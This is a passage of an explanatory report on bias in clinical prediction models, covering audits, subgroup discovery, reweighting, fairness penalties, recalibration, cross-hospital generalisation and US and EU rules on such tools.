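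### When a correct prediction describes an unjust outcome

Replacing a bad standard makes predictions both more accurate and more just. But accuracy and justice can conflict when a difference in outcomes is caused by unequal care. Suppose 100 poor patients and 100 rich patients have equally severe pneumonia. Thirty of the poor patients die, compared with 20 of the rich patients, because the poor patients' hospital has too few nurses. A model predicts a 30% risk of death for the poor patients and 20% for the rich patients. People disagree about whether this model is biased.

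Those who call it unbiased can point out that every number is right. If a hospital gives closer monitoring to patients with a risk above 25%, lowering the poor patients' scores to 20% would take monitoring away from the patients most likely to die. Paulus and Kent argue that when doctor and patient both want an accurate forecast, including race improves decisions for all groups if it adds important predictive information that the other inputs miss. The same reasoning would apply to poverty. They also note that nobody can establish why two groups differ from observational data alone. A developer who lowers the 30% is therefore replacing a measured rate with a guess.

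The argument for calling the model biased is that doctors will probably read a score of 30% as a measure of how ill the patient is, when ten of those percentage points are due to the hospital. On this view, death under current care is a proxy label for death under adequate care, and the model has label bias. Paulus and Kent take this view when doctors use the score to judge whether further treatment is futile, so their position depends on the decision as well as the model.

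McCradden and colleagues give the best argument for a third description, accurate and dangerous. They warn that forcing a model's predictions to look fair may hide an unfairness that persists. If the model gave everyone a 25% risk, its scores would be equal, but poor patients would still die more often. Staff might trust the model more because somebody had certified it as free of bias. The scores would no longer match what happens to patients, but this would become apparent only over time, not when doctors make decisions at the bedside. McCradden and colleagues consider fairness methods useful for revealing inequalities, but they want people to judge a model by what happens to patients after it is in use.

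Others also point to the limits of changing a score. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, the researcher Shah says it may be "wishful thinking" to assume that correcting an estimate will also correct who receives the benefit. In *Clinical Algorithms, Racism, and “Fairness” in Healthcare*, El-Azab and Nong (2023) argue that work on fairness generally neglects racism's role in health and does little to repair harm. The kidney case supports them. The new equation could prevent further delays, but patients already on the list recovered their lost time only because the transplant network ordered it.

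The pneumonia model seems best described as "accurate and dangerous", because the same 30% prediction can save a patient if staff respond with monitoring and harm one if they use it to justify giving up. But the people who call the model biased are right that a second number is missing. The hospital also needs to know that about 20 of its 100 poor patients would have died even with enough nurses, and that the other ten deaths were avoidable. It could estimate this by comparing its patients with similar ones at a better-staffed hospital. The estimate depends on the two groups being equally ill. This example assumes they were, but in a real hospital that would be the hardest thing to show.

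## Can the error be found and corrected?

A hospital needs to know each patient's score, group and outcome to find out whether a model makes worse predictions for some patients. Any of these can be missing or wrong. Correcting an error is harder, because most methods that shrink a gap between groups have drawbacks, and some shrink it by making predictions worse for everyone.

### How an audit works and where it fails

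An auditor starts by writing down what the hospital uses the score for, since this determines which errors matter most. For a warning score, these are usually missed cases. The auditor then chooses the groups, collects records not used in training, measures these errors in each group with a range of uncertainty, and tests whether chance could explain the difference. The bias checklist by Wang and colleagues adds 11 questions about possible sources of error, including whether an input is missing more often in one group and whether staff might interpret the same score differently for different patients.

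When researchers tried the checklist on four common hospital readmission models, they had concerns about the label in all four. Readmission measures how much people use hospitals, which depends on insurance and access to care as well as on illness. Auditing the models against recorded readmissions would miss this problem, just as auditing the cost score against costs would have.

Data on which groups patients belong to can also be missing. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) used three American databases. The largest covered about 8 million hospital patients, but the version the researchers had did not record race or ethnicity. In another database, of 26,170 intensive care patients, so few people in some groups had the outcomes being studied that the researchers compared only "White" and "Other". An error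 that affected only Black patients would be hard to find in either database.

Small groups are a problem even when the records are complete. In the first invented example, the model flagged 10 of the 20 patients in Group B who deteriorated, a sensitivity of 50%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the 95% range for a share p observed in n patients:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

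For Group B, with p = 0.5 and n = 20, the range is (0.596 ± 0.239) / 1.192, or 30% to 70%. In Group A the model flagged 70 of 80 patients, which gives a range of 78% to 93%. The two ranges do not overlap, so 20 cases are enough to detect a gap this large. But if the model had flagged 15 of the 20 patients in Group B, the range would be 53% to 89%, which includes Group A's 88%. The hospital could not then distinguish a real shortfall of 13 points from chance.

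To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 points, an auditor needs roughly 250 patients who have the condition. If 10% of Group B has the condition, that means about 2,500 patients from Group B. Since Group B makes up a fifth of the hospital's patients, the audit would need the records of about 12,500 people.

Auditors can also test whether a gap between groups could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) used this test on 1,000 synthetic patients in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*. A logistic regression's sensitivity differed by 26 points between men and women, which chance was unlikely to explain (P = 0.008). Another type of model had a gap of 5.5 points, which chance could easily explain (P = 0.57).

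The researchers deliberately gave men a lower chance of readmission in the data, and they describe the logistic regression's gap in sensitivity as bias. However, because men really were at lower risk, even the best possible model could have had such a gap. The test can rule out chance as the cause of the gap, but it cannot show that anyone could remove it.

### Letting software find the groups

The patient groups listed in hospital records may be only weakly related to a model's mistakes. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) instead used software to form the groups. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays from Stanford and tested it on 22,281 images.

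The software represented each image by the disease model's prediction and a list of numbers from CLIP, a general-purpose network that learned from pictures and text. It then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treated the images as points in 15 overlapping clouds and found the cloud positions and shapes that best matched them, and assigned each image to a cloud. The software did not use the diagnoses, so a hospital could sort new patients before their outcomes were known, although measuring the errors in each group would still require diagnoses.

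| | Groups from patient and image records | Groups found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The model caught 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but also had a higher false positive rate for them. For pleural effusion, models showed the opposite pattern in X-rays from the same hospital, missing more disease in Black patients. The groups found by software mostly reflected how staff had taken the X-ray, such as the beam direction, or whether tubes and other devices were visible. But in one group, made up disproportionately of men with a high body-mass index, the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts. In another, where patients more often needed an interpreter, it caught 37%.

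The method produces part of this wide range. Because the software sorts images partly by the model's prediction, it tends to group images with high scores together. If a group contained only patients above the threshold, sensitivity and the false positive rate would both be 100%, however good the model was. The group with the lowest accuracy comes close, with 98% for both. The group of heavier men is a more useful finding, although its sensitivity is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

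Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real X-rays, so Bissoto and colleagues created some to test the method. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to images so that both marks were linked to disease, and trained a model on the altered images. They then tested the model on images where the marks had no such link. The method separated all four combinations of marks and revealed gaps in accuracy that an audit of a single mark missed.

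The researchers searched the patient and image records for features that were unusually common or rare in the real groups. Some groups remained partly unexplained. For example, two groups that both had many visible devices differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

The researchers also retrained the model to do better on one poorly served group that included many patients with pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag), rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance. More immediately, a hospital can use the method to send patients in a poorly served group to a specialist, even if nobody can explain the group.

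### Reweighting and targeted sampling

One way to correct an error is to give a small patient group more influence in training. Reweighting counts each of its patients more heavily, and targeted sampling selects or recruits more of them.

In an earlier example, an abnormal blood result meant a 20% risk for 900 patients and a 40% risk for 100 others. A model that could not distinguish the groups predicted a 22% risk for both. If each patient in the small group counts nine times in training, the model predicts 30%. Its error for the small group falls from 18 points to 10, but its error for the large group rises from 2 points to 10. Reweighting cannot make the prediction right for both groups, because the model still has no input that separates them. Recruiting more patients is most useful when the model has the right inputs but too few examples.

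Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, tested reweighting on models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19. They trained the models on patients in Oxford and tested them in three other English hospital groups. The table shows how much sensitivity varied between ethnic groups, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

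| | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 13.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Decision trees, reweighted | 21.4 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| Neural network | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Neural network, reweighted | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Reweighting made the decision trees less equal in all three places and hardly changed the neural network. The researchers' own method, reinforcement learning with rewards designed to reduce ethnic bias, had the smallest variation of the models shown, but it raised more false alarms. In Portsmouth, its false positive rate was 49%, compared with 37% for the ordinary neural network.

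Another method, GroupDRO, focuses training on the group with the highest error. Bissoto and colleagues used it in the pacemaker experiment. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) warns that the method may reduce a model's overall performance.

### Penalties for unequal predictions

Training normally minimises prediction error, L. With a fairness penalty, it minimises L + λR, where R measures how far the model's predictions depart from a chosen standard of fairness between groups, such as equalized odds, and λ sets the weight given to that departure.

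Pfohl and colleagues tested six such penalties at ten strengths each, in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equalized odds, or for unequal scores among patients who had the outcome, made predictions worse for every group. They generally worsened calibration too. In one model of readmission, men and women were slightly further from the standard with the strongest penalty than with no penalty.

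A penalty for differences in the overall distribution of scores sometimes did better. For readmission at Stanford, it raised the AUROC for Black patients, the group whose patients the model had ranked least accurately, from 0.66 to 0.69. But pushing groups towards the same scores is hard to justify when one group is sicker. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed limit on unfairness might reduce accuracy less than a penalty does.

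Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in photographs of faces and offered an explanation in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero in every group, and a penalty on differences between groups has almost nothing to correct. The differences appear only on new images. Training with the penalty can still make the model worse, and this can be mistaken for progress because even a model that guesses at random has equal sensitivity in every group.

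The accuracy gap between two groups can shrink while both get worse predictions. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85% in one group and from 88% to 83% in the other, the gap shrinks from 7 points to 2. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy in the worst-served group as well as the gap. Of the methods they tested, only their own improved performance for disadvantaged groups, by generating extra synthetic face images for those groups. Medical image models often use similar networks, but training images of faces are much easier to obtain than images of rare diseases.

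Some later results on medical images are better. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports that one correction reduced the share of pleural effusion cases missed from 15.9% to 14.9% in White women and from 15.4% to 14.3% in Black women. The share rose from 13.6% to 13.9% in Asian women, who had been the best served. Most of the improvement therefore came from better predictions rather than from making the best-served group worse off, although changes this small might not recur in other patients.

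*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied corrections to the software that turns scanner data into a picture. An equalized odds penalty worked slightly better than reweighted sampling, with little loss of performance, but it reduced the bias between the sexes by a median of only 16.5%.

A different approach uses patients' characteristics to improve predictions instead of suppressing their influence. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that slightly adjusts a diagnostic model for each patient's age, sex and other details. On one public medical image dataset, it raised sensitivity by 4.1% over the best competing method, with larger gains for under-represented patients. This could help where a disease looks different in different groups, but it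 cannot correct biased labels.

### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Recalibration corrects the scores after training. The hospital compares scores with outcomes in each group and fits a conversion, for example

log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of score,

with a separate a and b for each group. In the invented case of nurse visits, uninsured patients had an average score of 10%, but 15% had an emergency admission. If b is 1, setting a to 0.46 turns a score of 10% into 15% and a score of 20% into 28%. Patients within the group keep the same order, so the group's AUROC does not change. If nurses are scarce, however, some patients in other groups will lose their visits.

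A separate threshold can have the same effect. If the hospital visits everyone who scores above 15%, it could leave the scores unchanged and visit uninsured patients who score above 10%. But if the scores are well calibrated, a lower threshold for one group means visiting someone with an 11% risk but not someone in another group with a 14% risk. That may equalise sensitivity, but the hospital would need a reason to visit the lower-risk patient first.

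Both methods require enough cases in each group. In the invented Group B, 20 of 200 patients deteriorated and the average score was 6.25%. The 95% range for the true rate is 6.6% to 15%, so the right correction could be anything from almost no change to more than doubling the scores. Both methods also use the patient's group to make a decision, which revives the dispute over using race in medical equations. Bissoto and colleagues suggest recalibrating for characteristics that are relevant to the disease, such as age or body-mass index.

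A developer may also have to choose between equal calibration and equal error rates, a conflict that the impossibility theorem predicts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, X-ray models with smaller gaps between groups in how often they wrongly called sick patients healthy tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age groups and −0.64 for racial groups.

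### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

The same study tested whether corrections keep working when a model moves to another hospital. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four findings, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. When ordinary models looked for an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some corrections, including GroupDRO, closed this gap with little change in AUROC. These results show that making a model fairer doesn't always make it less accurate, at least when the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients.

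The researchers then ran the models on X-rays from other places. Models with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the relationship was positive but weak.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives an example in the other direction. A model trained at Stanford wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The model would have passed an audit at Stanford and then missed more illness in women in Boston.

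Models whose internal features encoded less about patients' age, sex or race often stayed fairer in new places. In Boston, too, models that encoded more about age had larger gaps between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding". This supports the idea that some X-ray models use demographic shortcuts, although a correlation across models cannot prove it. Developers who cannot test at every hospital can sensibly choose models that encode less demographic information, but this does not guarantee fairness.

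*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains why a general guarantee of correction is unlikely. Every correction method assumes something about how the differences in the data arose, and that assumption cannot be confirmed from the data alone. A hospital therefore has to audit a model on its own patients, even if the developer has already corrected it.

### What the law requires

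In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued the most direct American rule on biased models under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The rule prohibits hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes simple formulas as well as AI. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It did not require a statistical audit. An X-ray model whose only input is the image appears to be covered by the general ban but not by the duty to identify tools.

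The department has since issued a final rule ending the use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can count as discrimination if it harms one group more without adequate justification. This standard suits cases of biased models because their developers rarely intend harm. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may weaken that protection too. A hospital should check the current rules before relying on the 2024 wording.

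Federal transparency requirements apply to developers of certified record software. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what they had to disclose about decision support tools by the end of 2024, including each tool's intended use, its training and test data, and any use of demographic or social information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 required items for predictive tools, among them known risks and performance. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

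The government's new rule eliminates these disclosures, often called model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. When the government proposed this, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, notes that the final rule is much narrower overall than the proposal. It removes 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but it still eliminates the model cards.

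ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts take effect on 1 January 2027. The disclosure requirements therefore formally remain in force until at least 27 December 2026. After that, hospitals will depend more on what they can negotiate with vendors. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

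The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale. Bissoto and colleagues list the duties most relevant to uneven performance as data governance, robustness, human oversight, information that helps users interpret results, and monitoring after sale. The Act also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, it lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which could help with missing demographic data.

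These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Either way, they do not yet bind device makers in December 2026. The Act separately classes emergency triage systems as high-risk. The duties for those systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would delay them to December 2027 at the latest.

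### Does anyone check?

There is little public evidence that developers or hospitals check for these errors. The US regulator had authorised 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 4% of approved devices came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors, and fewer than 19% with information on age groups. Some manufacturers may have run tests without publishing the results, but hospitals cannot use those results unless the manufacturers share them.

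Testing a model in many places does not show whether it performs worse for some patient groups unless researchers compare those groups. Wang and colleagues examined four readmission models that had already been evaluated in other hospitals or countries. None of those evaluations compared performance for Black and White patients, even though Black patients in the United States have higher readmission rates than average.
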